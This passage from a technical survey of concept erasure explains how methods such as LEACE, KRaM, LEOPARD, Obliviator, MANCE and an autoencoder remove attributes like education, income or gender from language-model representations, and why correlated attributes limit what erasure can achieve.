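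If C is not invertible, erasure leaves some of the attribute behind. For example, annotators might recognise low education but guess at random between middle and high. The people they label "middle" and "high" would then have the same average, (1.5, 0.5). LEACE would remove only the direction that separates low education from the rest, and a probe trained on correct labels could still distinguish middle from high.

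Mistakes that depend on the text are more serious, and they are common when researchers use a stand-in for the attribute. Take neighbourhood income as a stand-in for a person's own income, with a correlation of 0.23, as Moss and colleagues found for American households and census tracts. Suppose one coordinate of the representation equals a person's own income and another equals their neighbourhood's, both in standard units. An eraser fitted to neighbourhood income makes these changes:

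- own income → own income − 0.23 × neighbourhood income
- neighbourhood income → 0

The eraser has removed all information about the neighbourhood but almost none about the person's own income, which still correlates with the first coordinate at 0.97. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the proxy differs from the true attribute in ways that users' texts reveal, for example through place names or mentions of local transport.

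Subramanian and colleagues used such a stand-in when they labelled the people in their biographies as wealthy or not, according to the country linked to the places and institutions in each biography's first sentence. A manual check of more than 200 biographies found the labels 93% accurate, but it only tested whether they matched the country's economic status. A poor person in a rich country is still labelled wealthy. An eraser fitted to these labels would mainly remove signs of the country, which the text often states outright.

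Labels that a language model guesses from a conversation have the same weakness, because the guess depends entirely on the text. If the model labels users who write in slang as less educated, the eraser will remove slang along with whatever slang reveals about schooling. Probes trained on the same guesses would not detect the problem, so a fair test needs at least some users whose education is known from another source.

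### Erasing at every layer

LEACE makes the representations at one layer linearly guarded, but the layers that follow are nonlinear. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even after developers remove a whole bias subspace at one layer, the next layer can recover the information that remains encoded nonlinearly. A common response is to erase the attribute at every layer.

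Erasers fitted separately to each layer of the original model may not work when applied together, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. *LEACE* introduced *concept scrubbing*, which fits the erasers in order from the first layer onward. It applies each eraser, runs the edited representations through that layer, and fits the next eraser to the result.

The paper's only large test erased parts of speech, as labelled by a separate program, from the inputs to every layer of seven language models. It used about 4 million pieces of text to fit the erasers and another 4 million or so for testing. The table shows the prediction error of four of the models after erasure, in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that also equalises the averages but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates.

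| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Guessing from frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did almost no damage, so the damage depended on which directions LEACE removed. After scrubbing, both Pythia models in the table did worse than a method that predicts tokens only from how common they are. Predicting the next word depends heavily on parts of speech and probably much less on a user's class or age, so scrubbing class or age should do less damage, but this experiment didn't test that.

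*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) later removed grammatical information from translation models and used linear probes on the last encoder layer to check that it was gone. Word-for-word translation, which doesn't need grammar, became only slightly worse. Linear probes can't detect information that remains in nonlinear form, but the paper argues from the models' behaviour that such information mattered little for its tasks.

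A user attribute applies to a whole conversation, but a chatbot computes a vector for every token in it. An eraser fitted to all these vectors at once equalises only the groups' averages over all positions. If some coordinate is higher for older users early in a conversation and lower for them at the end, the differences can cancel in the average, and a probe that reads only the final position could still detect age. Fitting separate erasers at a few important positions, such as the end of each user message, would reduce this risk but would need enough data at each position.

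### What nonlinear probes still find

Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways, such as their spread, as the four clusters in the earlier example do. Suppose that after erasure, users with low education are split evenly between −1 and 1 on some coordinate, users with middle education are all at 0, and users with high education are split evenly between −2 and 2. All three averages are 0, but squaring the coordinate gives 1, 0 and 4, which identifies each user's education exactly. A small neural network can easily learn to do this.

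In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much such networks recover in practice. They took representations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and erased three two-valued attributes, one at a time. These were the gender of the person in a biography, whether a response was safe, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. After LEACE, new nonlinear probes were on average 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common value. The probes fell to chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and attribute. After INLP, the average advantage was about 14 points.

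The amount left over varied widely between attributes. Linear methods were already enough for sycophancy, so the average for gender and safety must be above 19 points. When Avitan and colleagues also removed the two directions in which the groups' spread differed most, the average advantage fell to about 9 points, so differences in spread, like those in the education example, seem to account for much of what LEACE leaves behind.

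The difference between linear and nonlinear probes was even larger in the tests on celebrity photographs. Linear probes scored at most 0.554 on the erased representations with new photographs, while the nonlinear probes of He and colleagues scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on the same representations.

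## Nonlinear erasure of categorical, continuous and vector-valued attributes

An eraser must make representations statistically independent of the attribute to defeat nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. No simple formula like LEACE's achieves this, so the methods below find an edit iteratively. Each uses a different measure of the remaining dependence, which determines the kinds of attribute it can handle.

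### Pushing similar people apart

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed KRaM (Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximizer) to accept categorical, continuous and vector-valued labels. Probes can predict an attribute when people with similar values have similar representations. KRaM therefore trains a neural network to transform each representation so that the new representations of people with similar values are far apart.

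KRaM needs a kernel, *K*, that measures how similar two people's labels are. For categories, the researchers used a kernel that checks only whether the labels are identical. For continuous and vector-valued attributes, they used a Gaussian kernel based on the distance between the labels. If the kernel's width is 10 years, a 25-year-old has a similarity of 0.98 to a 27-year-old, 0.14 to a 45-year-old and almost 0 to a 65-year-old, so KRaM doesn't need age groups. If class consists of separate scores for education, income and occupation, the distance is between whole profiles, so two people with the same total can still count as very different. The developer has to decide how many years of schooling count as much as a $10,000 difference in income.

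KRaM also needs a measure of how much space the representations take up. It uses the *rate-distortion function*, an estimate of how many bits it takes to record a set of vectors to within an error ε. For *n* vectors of *d* numbers each, stacked as the rows of *Z*,

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) · ZZᵀ)

Each entry of ZZᵀ is the product of two people's vectors, which is large if they point the same way. Vectors that spread out in many directions give a high R(Z), so it acts as a measure of volume. A second version multiplies each entry by the similarity of the two people's labels:

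R(Z | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) · (ZZᵀ ⊙ K))

This version rises when people with similar labels move apart. Training maximises

R(Z | K) − λ · |R(Z) − b|

where *b* is the volume of the original representations and λ sets how strictly to preserve it. Without the second term, the network could raise R(Z | K) by spreading everyone outwards, and a curved boundary might still separate the groups. Shrinking the volume instead would hide the attribute only by making everyone alike.

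In this example, two people have low education, two have high education, and d/nε² is 1. All vectors have length 1 because KRaM requires equal lengths.

| Arrangement | Low education | High education | Volume | Volume weighted by label similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| B | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1.58 | 2 |
| C | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 1.58 | 2 |

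Moving from A to B raises the weighted volume to its maximum and makes the two groups identical, without changing the overall volume. But C scores as well as B, because reversing the sign of anyone's vector never changes either volume. In C, the two coordinates add up to 1 for everyone with low education and −1 for everyone with high education, so a linear probe can still tell the groups apart. A perfect score on KRaM's objective therefore doesn't guarantee erasure, even against linear probes, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

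### What KRaM left in the crime data

The main test with a continuous attribute used UCI Crimes, a table of statistics about American communities. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues erased the share of Black residents, then used the edited representations to predict crimes per capita. They knew of no earlier erasure method for continuous labels, so they divided the share into bins to adapt three existing methods: INLP, a linear method called RLACE, and FaRM, the nonlinear method from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*.

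The errors in the table are mean squared errors. The last column shows what fraction of the half of the dataset most similar to each community is still in the most similar half after erasure. Chance would give 0.50.

| Representations | Error predicting share of Black residents | Error predicting crime | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.030 | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| RLACE, binned labels | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.81 |
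| INLP, binned labels | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.90 |
| FaRM, binned labels | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.62 |
| KRaM, linear version | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.69 |
| KRaM | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.50 |

KRaM made the attribute hardest to predict, but it also raised the error for crime by half and kept few of the original neighbours. FaRM removed less of the attribute but did less damage. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a kernel works better than bins. A cleaner test would run KRaM with both kinds of label. The attribute also seemed easier to predict after RLACE than before, even though deleting directions can't add information, so the probes were somewhat unreliable.

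These results don't demonstrate complete removal. KRaM raised the probe's error from 0.030 to 0.104, only about a third of the way to the 0.251 for random representations. A better benchmark is the error of the best constant guess, which equals the variance of the attribute, because removal is complete when no probe beats that guess. A share between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the probe trained on random vectors did worse than a constant guess, presumably because it fitted noise. If the shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a constant guess would have an error of 0.083, and the probe trained on KRaM's output, with its error of 0.104, would have learned nothing useful.

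Even that wouldn't prove independence, because a probe scored by squared error can miss a strong dependence, as in the earlier example of age and income.

The benchmark is clearer for a two-valued attribute such as dialect. KRaM did not fully erase dialect from representations of tweets. A probe could still predict it with 54.0% accuracy, compared with 50.5% on random representations.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested KRaM on a vector-valued attribute, using online comments with six scores for the religions mentioned. KRaM made most of the scores harder to predict than other methods did, with errors up to 76% higher than under the best of them. Accuracy at recognising toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%. This is the closest published test to erasing class as a set of scores. However, they evaluated each score separately, so they could have missed information about combinations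 of scores.

A limited search found no later method designed to erase continuous attributes from existing representations. The penalty by Kong and colleagues accepts continuous attributes, but it is meant for training new representations.

### Matching whole distributions

Most later methods work with categories. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which compares the groups' distributions directly. It uses a kernel measure called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For two groups,

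MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 · average similarity between the groups

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can detect differences that LEACE ignores. In the earlier example, users with low education were split evenly between −1 and 1 on one coordinate, while users with middle education were all at 0. With a kernel of width 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within the low-education group, 1 within the middle-education group and 0.61 between the two, so MMD² is about 0.35 even though both groups average 0.

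LEOPARD searches for the projection that makes MMD as small as possible while keeping a chosen number of dimensions and deleting the rest. For attributes with more than two values, it adds up MMD² over every pair of groups. Three education levels make 3 pairs, but the earlier 36 combinations of education, income and age would make 630. A batch of 8,192 people, a size the researchers used in some tests, would average about 228 people per combination, with far fewer in the rare ones.

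This scheme needs groups to compare, so it doesn't fit continuous attributes. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest FaRM or KRaM for those, although the KRaM experiments used binned labels for FaRM. Because LEOPARD's edit is restricted to a projection, it may have to delete all six dimensions if ages lie along a curve that bends through six.

LEOPARD is one of the few methods tested on an attribute with three values. The researchers took vectors for 21,996 words and erased information about whether each word was male-biased, female-biased or neutral. Applying LEACE first improved the results, and a nonlinear probe was then 36.3% accurate, against 33.3% for guessing. KRaM and FaRM did about equally well at 36.1% and 36.4%, but LEOPARD kept more of each word's neighbours (0.76, against 0.62 and 0.67).

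This attribute was unusually easy to erase. Its three labels were bands of each word's position along a gender direction in the same vectors, which a linear formula could compute exactly. No such formula defines a user's class. On tweets labelled by dialect, LEOPARD did worse than KRaM and FaRM at both erasing dialect and preserving sentiment, which fits the earlier finding that dialect is encoded partly in nonlinear form.

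Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measure dependence with HSIC, the kernel measure described earlier. Their method trains a network to minimise

HSIC(z, attribute) − τ₁ · HSIC(z, original) − τ₂ · HSIC(z, previous round) − τ₃ · HSIC(z, task label)

where *z* is the edited representation and the τ's are weights. The last term is optional, since developers may not know what the representations will be used for.

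The terms conflict, so Obliviator works in rounds. After each round of training, it selects from the functions of *z* that have zero covariance with the attribute, as measured with the kernel, those most strongly related to the original representation, the previous version and the task. These become the input to the next round. Earlier kernel methods stopped after one linear erasure in the kernel's feature space, which left nonlinear patterns in that space intact.

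HSIC only needs a kernel for the labels, so Obliviator could in principle erase income in dollars or a profile of class scores. But its main experiments test it only on gender and race, each with two values. In those experiments, Obliviator brought the accuracy of nonlinear probes close to chance, while the best earlier method left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

Zero HSIC guarantees independence only if it holds for the whole population, but training uses a sample. As with HGR, sufficiently flexible functions could be fitted to show a relationship in any sample, so Akbari and colleagues assume that real dependence is smooth. The eraser could therefore fail to remove a dependence that is real but very irregular.

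### Editing against a probe

An eraser can also turn a representation into one that no ordinary text would produce, and damage other information in the process. MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues published in July 2026, tries to avoid this by keeping representations on the manifold that natural ones occupy.

1. Train a nonlinear probe to predict the attribute.
2. For each representation, find the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
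3. Look up the nearest unedited representations and keep only the part of that direction along which they vary.
4. Reduce the representation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours.

The method repeats steps 2 to 4 for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' spread differs most.

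Avitan and colleagues compared methods on the 39 combinations of language model and attribute described earlier, limiting how much each method could reduce accuracy on another task. With a limit of 3 percentage points, MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 combinations, and in those, probes did no better on average than a constant guess. After Obliviator, probes beat a constant guess by an average of 4.0 points. The difference was largest for gender, where the other task was recognising professions. With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ reduced probes to chance in 12 of 13 models, and Obliviator did so in none. After a version of MANCE++ that could move representations in any direction, probes kept an average advantage of 9.8 points, which suggests that staying near natural representations helps.

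These averages somewhat overstate how complete the erasure is, because for every iterative method the researchers reported the round in which test accuracy came closest to chance. With 2,400 test examples, accuracy varies by about a percentage point through luck alone, so choosing among dozens of rounds favors those that happened to land near chance. Avitan and colleagues also say that their measurements with a fixed set of probes do not guarantee erasure.

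MANCE was designed for two-valued attributes. A footnote suggests using one-versus-rest probes for attributes with more values, but no experiment tests this. Its practical advantage is that the edited vectors keep their original number of dimensions, so a developer can put them back into the model. Obliviator's output can have a different number, which is fine for testing with probes but doesn't work for editing a running chatbot.

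### Keeping everything except the attribute

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a simpler way to preserve other information. Their *autoencoder* consists of two networks. The encoder turns a representation *x* into a code *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *z* and the person's attribute value *c*. Training minimises

average ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The first term keeps information in *z*, and the second removes the attribute. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so *z* doesn't need to contain it.

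In the earlier four-cluster example, lower-SES users were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and upper-SES users at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Let *z* be the first coordinate. It is 1 for half of each class and −1 for the other half, so it is independent of SES. The decoder can still recover the second coordinate, which equals *z* for lower-SES users and −*z* for upper-SES users, so only SES has been removed.

The theory behind the first term is an identity that holds whenever *z* is independent of the attribute:

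I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The left side is the information that *z* holds about the original representation. H(X | C) is the uncertainty about the original given only the attribute, and H(X | Z, C) is the uncertainty that remains given *z* as well. The eraser can't change the first term, so it preserves the most information when perfect reconstruction reduces the second to zero. In the example, knowing someone's class leaves two possible clusters, or one bit of uncertainty, and *z* supplies that bit.

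Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and *z* is exactly independent of the attribute, no other code computed from *x* and independent of the attribute contains more information about *x*. The theorem covers attributes with any number of discrete values and assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. It describes the ideal solution, which training may not reach.

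The usual benchmark for these methods is *Bias in Bios*, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The table shows how accurately nonlinear probes predicted gender and profession from BERT's representations after gender erasure. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
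| No erasure | 99% | 80% |
| FaRM | 59% | 56% |
| KRaM | 56% | 51% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, keeping 150 dimensions | 56% | 66% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder kept far more information about professions than Obliviator did, without using profession labels. The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, whose probes were probably weaker, so they are only roughly comparable with the last three, from Simai and colleagues. The autoencoder also did better on three other language models, but erasure was less complete on one of them. With LLaMA, at a gender accuracy of about 63%, profession accuracy was about 81% for the autoencoder and 66% to 74% for Obliviator.

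### How few tests involve more than two values

| Method | Labels it accepts | Main tests with more than two values |
|---|---|---|
| KRaM | Categorical, continuous and vector-valued | Artificial continuous data; share of Black residents; scores for religion and gender |
| LEOPARD | Categorical | Male-biased, female-biased and neutral words |
| Obliviator | Any with a suitable kernel, in principle | None |
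| MANCE | Two-valued; others through one-versus-rest probes | None |
| Autoencoder | Categorical | Artificial data with four groups |

None of these tests involves erasing class, education or age. The best results on language models' text representations are for binary gender, race and safety. The newest methods have the least evidence on attributes with many values.

Simai and colleagues tested the autoencoder on four groups by cutting a continuous score into quarters and erasing the quarter each example belonged to. Probes then identified the quarter no better than the 25% expected from guessing. As with age groups, however, erasing the category can leave differences within it.

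### Why a failed probe doesn't prove independence

Researchers judge all these methods mainly by training new probes on the edited representations. If a probe can predict the attribute, information about it remains, but a failed probe doesn't prove the information is gone, because the probe may have been the wrong kind or had too little data.

Simai and colleagues found evidence of this in their own results. They erased dialect from representations of tweets in two datasets. In the one labelled for sentiment, three additional kinds of probe all scored within about a percentage point of always guessing the same label. The researchers then tested independence directly by calculating HSIC between the codes and the dialect labels and comparing it with the values from 500 shuffles of the labels. They rejected independence if the real value was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. If the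 codes were independent of dialect, the test would still reject independence about 1 time in 20.

| Tweets in each test | Rejections out of 20, sentiment dataset | Rejections out of 20, mention dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 13 |

The codes were the same throughout, so the dependence had always been there but took more data to detect. It was weak, since HSIC had fallen at least 67-fold in both datasets. But a company with millions of conversations could look for much weaker patterns than a test on 5,000 tweets could detect.

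The kind of probe also matters, and a more elaborate probe is not always a stronger one. On the dataset that records whether a tweet mentions another user, a four-layer neural network predicted dialect with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% from always guessing the same dialect. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar examples, reached 57.3%.

Different ways of scoring the same experiment can also give conflicting results. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests on *Bias in Bios*, probes predicted gender less accurately after LEOPARD (54.1% when it kept 50 dimensions) than after FaRM (58.8%). But FaRM erased gender more thoroughly as measured by *minimum description length*, a score of how hard it is to learn gender from the representations (237 kilobits, against 194 for LEOPARD).

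Accuracy has a particular weakness when an attribute has more than two values. Suppose half of users have middle education, a quarter low and a quarter high. After erasure, one yes-or-no feature remains, which half of users have:

| | Low education | Middle education | High education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the feature | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Users without it | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The best guess is "middle" for everyone, so a perfect probe is right 50% of the time, the same as a constant guess. Yet users with the feature are nine times as likely to have low education as high, and users without it are nine times as likely to have high education as low. A test that scores the probe's probabilities, rather than only its best guess, would reveal this difference. The problem can't arise with two equally common values, because any shift in the odds changes the best guess. Methods that pass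 the balanced, two-valued benchmarks could therefore fail in this way on education without anyone noticing.

A probe that fails across the whole population can also succeed within part of it, as in the earlier examples of travellers and mismatched education and income. He and colleagues recommend giving the probe a second attribute and scoring it separately among people who share the same value of that attribute. For instance, researchers auditing the erasure of education would check whether probes can predict it among people with similar incomes. They should look at each income group's score, since the average can look good even if the probe succeeds in one group.

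Better audits can rule out more kinds of leakage, but no finite test can rule out every weak or irregular dependence. Failed probes can support only a limited claim, such as that no probe of the kinds tested beat a constant guess after training on 50,000 users.

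## Why correlated attributes limit what erasure can achieve

If wanted information is correlated with an attribute, no method can remove the attribute completely and keep all of that information. Little is lost when the attribute has little to do with anything else the model needs. But education, income, occupation and age are correlated with one another, so completely erasing any one of them also removes some information about the others.

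If an edited representation is independent of education, then by the data processing inequality, so is anything computed from it. Income isn't independent of education, so nobody can compute everyone's exact income from such a representation. An edit that preserves everyone's exact income therefore leaves information that helps predict education.

This reasoning applies to any method and any model. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a similar result for image generators. When concepts are entangled, no method can perfectly erase one and leave its neighbours perfectly intact. The results of thirteen existing methods were consistent with the limit the paper derives.

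### Education and income

Suppose education and income follow bell-shaped distributions, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and correlate at 0.4. This number is illustrative, though several of the measured correlations are close to it. A representation has one coordinate for each. We can split income into a part that education predicts and a remainder:

income = 0.4 · education + remainder

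The remainder is independent of education and has a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

If a developer deletes the education coordinate and leaves income intact, 16% of the variance in education is still predictable from income, because the correlation between them is 0.4 and 0.4² = 0.16. If the developer removes education fully, at most 84% of the variance in income is still predictable. Nonlinear methods can't exceed this limit. When a representation is independent of education, the best prediction of education from it is always the average, 0. The best prediction of income is then the best prediction of the part of income left over after subtracting what education linearly predicts, and that part has only 84% of the variance.

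Developers can also choose a point between these extremes. If they allow a share r² of education's variance to stay predictable, the most they can keep of income's variance is

(0.4 · r + √0.84 · √(1 − r²))²

| Variance of education still predictable | Most of income's variance still predictable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 4% | 96% |
| 9% | 99% |
| 16% | 100% |

The last part of the erasure loses the most information about income. Reducing leakage from 16% to 4% loses about 4 percentage points, and reducing it from 4% to zero loses about 12 more.

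### Several correlated features

Real conversations contain many clues to education, which predict it better together than separately. Take two proxies, such as the reading level of a user's messages and the status of the job they mention. If each correlates at 0.5 with education, each predicts 25% of its variance. If they also correlate at 0.4 with each other, together they predict

2 · 0.5² / (1 + 0.4) ≈ 36%

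Ten proxies with the same correlations would predict 54%. A developer who tests features one at a time will therefore underestimate how much they reveal together.

Removing education from both proxies leaves each with 75% of its variance. It also lowers the correlation between them to 0.2, because education accounted for part of the original correlation.

Similar arithmetic shows how much of class is lost when education is erased. Suppose education, income and occupation all correlate at 0.4 with one another, and class is their equal-weight sum. The sum has a variance of 3 + 6 · 0.4 = 5.4 and a covariance with education of 1 + 2 · 0.4 = 1.8. Education therefore accounts for 1.8²/5.4 = 60% of the variance in class, and the other 40% is still predictable after education is fully erased. A developer who wants to keep class would lose much of it, but erasing education would not be enough to remove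 class.

### A ceiling on information

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a ceiling on the total information an eraser can keep. If the edited representation Z is independent of the attribute A, its information about the original representation X satisfies

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues reaches this same maximum in theory. An eraser that keeps more information than this must leak at least one bit about the attribute for every extra bit.

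The paper also constructs erasers that reach the ceiling when the groups' distributions have the same probabilities, even if each group assigns them to different representations. The eraser matches each representation in one group with an equally common one in every other group, and gives all the matched representations the same code.

An eraser that keeps the most information in total may still lose the information people want. This example compares two erasers on 100 people whose education and income are each low or high and correlate at 0.4. The *matching code* follows the paper's construction. The *withholding code* hides the incomes of some people, chosen at random within their row of the table.

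| Education | Income | People | Matching code | Withholding code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 35 | "common" | 15 "low", 20 "withheld" |
| Low | High | 15 | "rare" | 15 "high" |
| High | Low | 15 | "rare" | 15 "low" |
| High | High | 35 | "common" | 15 "high", 20 "withheld" |

Both codes are independent of education, since each code value is equally frequent in the two education groups. Both also keep 0.88 bits of information about the original, which is the maximum. But the matching code records only whether someone's income is typical for their education. It is useless for predicting income, because half of the people with each code value, "common" or "rare", have low incomes and half have high ones.

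The withholding code gives the exact income of 60 people and no information about the income of the other 40, so someone using it could guess 80% of incomes correctly. No code that is independent of education allows better accuracy. Guesses based on such a code must be "low income" equally often in both education groups, but the true rates are 70% and 30%, so at least 20% of the guesses will be wrong.

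According to the paper, no eraser can reach the ceiling when the groups' distributions don't match in this way. That seems too pessimistic if the eraser can use randomness. If 35 of the 50 people with low education had low incomes, but only 25 of the 50 with high education did, the developer could withhold 10 low incomes from the first group and 10 high incomes from the second. The resulting code would again be independent of education and reach the ceiling.

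The paper assumes that no representation could belong to two groups, so an eraser can always identify the right group. In practice, groups inevitably overlap, as Saillenfest (2026) points out in *MUtE*. Saillenfest's own eraser predicts each person's group and applies a transformation fitted to that group, so wrong predictions prevent the edited groups from matching exactly. The ceiling still applies when groups overlap, but it is harder to reach. Overlap matters more for class than for gender in biographies, which probes can predict almost perfectly. An eraser for class would often apply the wrong group's transformation, though there would also be less information to erase.

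### When the rest is not independent

In their theory, Simai and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that everything worth keeping, which they call U, is independent of the attribute. Whether this assumption holds depends less on whether an independent part exists than on whether that part is what developers want to keep. In the bell-shaped example, U could be the part of income that education doesn't predict. In the example of 100 people, it could be the "common" or "rare" label. Income itself couldn't be U in either example, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that erasure preserves it.

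Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised and tested what happens when it fails. Their test is the simulation with four groups mentioned earlier, in which U consists of three independent traits. They calculated a score from the first trait and random noise,

score = α · trait 1 + √(1 − α²) · noise

and cut it into quarters to form the groups, which play the role of the attribute. At α = 0 the groups have nothing to do with the traits, and at α = 1 the first trait determines the group. They combined the traits and group into representations of 16 numbers and trained a new autoencoder on 6,000 examples for each of nine values of α.

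Probes did no better than chance at any value of α, and the two unrelated traits stayed almost perfectly predictable from the edited representations. Only the first trait became harder to predict as α rose, and most of it survived up to α = 0.5. The autoencoder also became gradually less accurate at converting examples from one group to another, with squared error rising from 0.011 to 0.206, compared with about 1.5 for leaving the examples unchanged.

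Much of the loss in the first trait was unavoidable. The four groups capture about 86% of the score's variance, so they account for 0.86 · α² of the first trait's variance. An eraser that makes representations independent of the groups could therefore keep at most 78% of that variance at α = 0.5, and 14% at α = 1.

The simulation supports the claim that mild violations of the assumption do mild damage. But two of its three traits were unrelated to the attribute by design. Nearly everything about a user that might be useful to a chatbot is likely to be related to education or class to some degree, as the first trait was to the attribute in the simulation.

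### Protecting a chosen task

A developer who knows which information matters can try to protect it directly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, extend LEACE in this way. Their method is called SPLINCE, or SPLICE in an early version of the paper. It finds the linear edit P that changes the representation *x* least under two conditions:

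- Cov(Px, attribute) = 0
- Cov(Px, task) = Cov(x, task)

Zero covariance with the attribute provides linear guardedness, as in LEACE. The other condition keeps every coordinate's covariance with the chosen task unchanged. The table shows both methods applied to the bell-shaped example, with education as the attribute and income as the task.

| | Education coordinate | Income coordinate | Their covariances with income |
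|---|---|---|---|
| Before | education | income | 0.4 and 1 |
| LEACE | 0 | remainder | 0 and 0.84 |
| SPLINCE | 0.48 · remainder | 1.19 · remainder | 0.4 and 1 |

SPLINCE restores the covariances by amplifying what remains after erasure. It can't recover the part of income that education predicts, so 84% of income's variance is still predictable after either edit.

Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this point. A linear classifier retrained on the edited representations, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. This is because the two methods delete the same directions, and the deleted directions determine how much linear information is lost.

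SPLINCE can help when the classifier has such a penalty or when later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a chatbot. Suppose a fixed layer estimates income from the income coordinate, and two users' incomes differ by $10,000. After LEACE, the layer's estimates for them would differ by $8,400 on average. After SPLINCE, they would differ by $10,000 on average, though with more random error.

To test SPLINCE, Holstege and colleagues varied how strongly the task correlated with the attribute in the training data, then used test data with no such correlation. One task was to recognise professors' biographies after erasing gender. Another was to recognise toxic comments after erasing their language (English, German or French), which makes it one of the few erasure tests with a three-valued attribute. They report that SPLINCE outperformed other linear erasers, including in a highly imbalanced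 setting.

The protected information can still be revealing in combination with other facts. The remainder is independent of education on its own, but anyone who also knows the person's income can calculate

education = (income − remainder) / 0.4

A user who mentions their salary in a later message would supply the missing number, and this is also true after LEACE. Other influences in real representations would make the calculation less exact. When the distribution is not bell-shaped, nonlinear probes might also predict education from the edited representation alone, since neither method guards against them.

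### Losses caused by the model

Correlations among people set a minimum cost, but a model can add to it by encoding two attributes together when it doesn't need to. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much erasing one concept damages another:

interference = 1 − (score after erasure / score before erasure)

The score is how much better a probe predicts the second concept than a constant guess does. In the bell-shaped example, erasing education lowers the score for income from 1 to 0.84, so the interference is 0.16. If a model showed much more interference than the population correlation requires, some of the damage should be avoidable.

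Pont and Garth edited representations to disentangle the unwanted concept from the task before applying existing erasers. At similar levels of leakage, accuracy in the worst-performing group was on average 21.89 percentage points higher than without this first edit.

Akbari and colleagues found that the amount of useful information lost through erasure varies between language models. They erased gender from representations of biographies and gave their eraser the profession labels so that it could preserve information about profession. With representations from DeepSeek, a newer and larger model than BERT, full erasure reduced profession accuracy only mildly. They conclude that the trade-off between erasing gender and preserving profession reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. Both can contribute, because professions do differ by gender,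 so no eraser could keep everyone's exact profession, and BERT's representations appear to add to that minimum loss.

The trade-off also depends on the sample. Akbari and colleagues erased dialect from tweets and varied how strongly it was related to sentiment. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The trade-off worsened as the imbalance grew, which they attribute to biased estimates of dependence.

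The basic argument predicts the same result even with perfect estimates. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, dialect and sentiment correlate at 0.6 in this sample. A code independent of dialect could then identify sentiment at most 70% of the time. A developer who fits an eraser to an unrepresentative sample may therefore lose information because of correlations that don't exist among real users.

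### Less demanding goals

One reply to the argument is that complete removal is often unnecessary. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines *relaxed erasure*, which aims for the lowest possible leakage at a chosen level of utility, and suggests it for fairness because outcomes can be fair without complete erasure. Allowing 1% of education's variance to stay predictable would let an eraser keep 91% of income's variance instead of 84%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the use, since leakage that hardly matters in one answer to one user could still have a measurable effect across millions of users.

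Another option is *conditional independence*. The developer chooses some information to keep, such as a user's job, and requires the representation to be independent of education among people with the same job. The representation then predicts education no better than the job does. This resembles equalized odds in the insurance example, where premiums had to be independent of age among people with the same claim costs.

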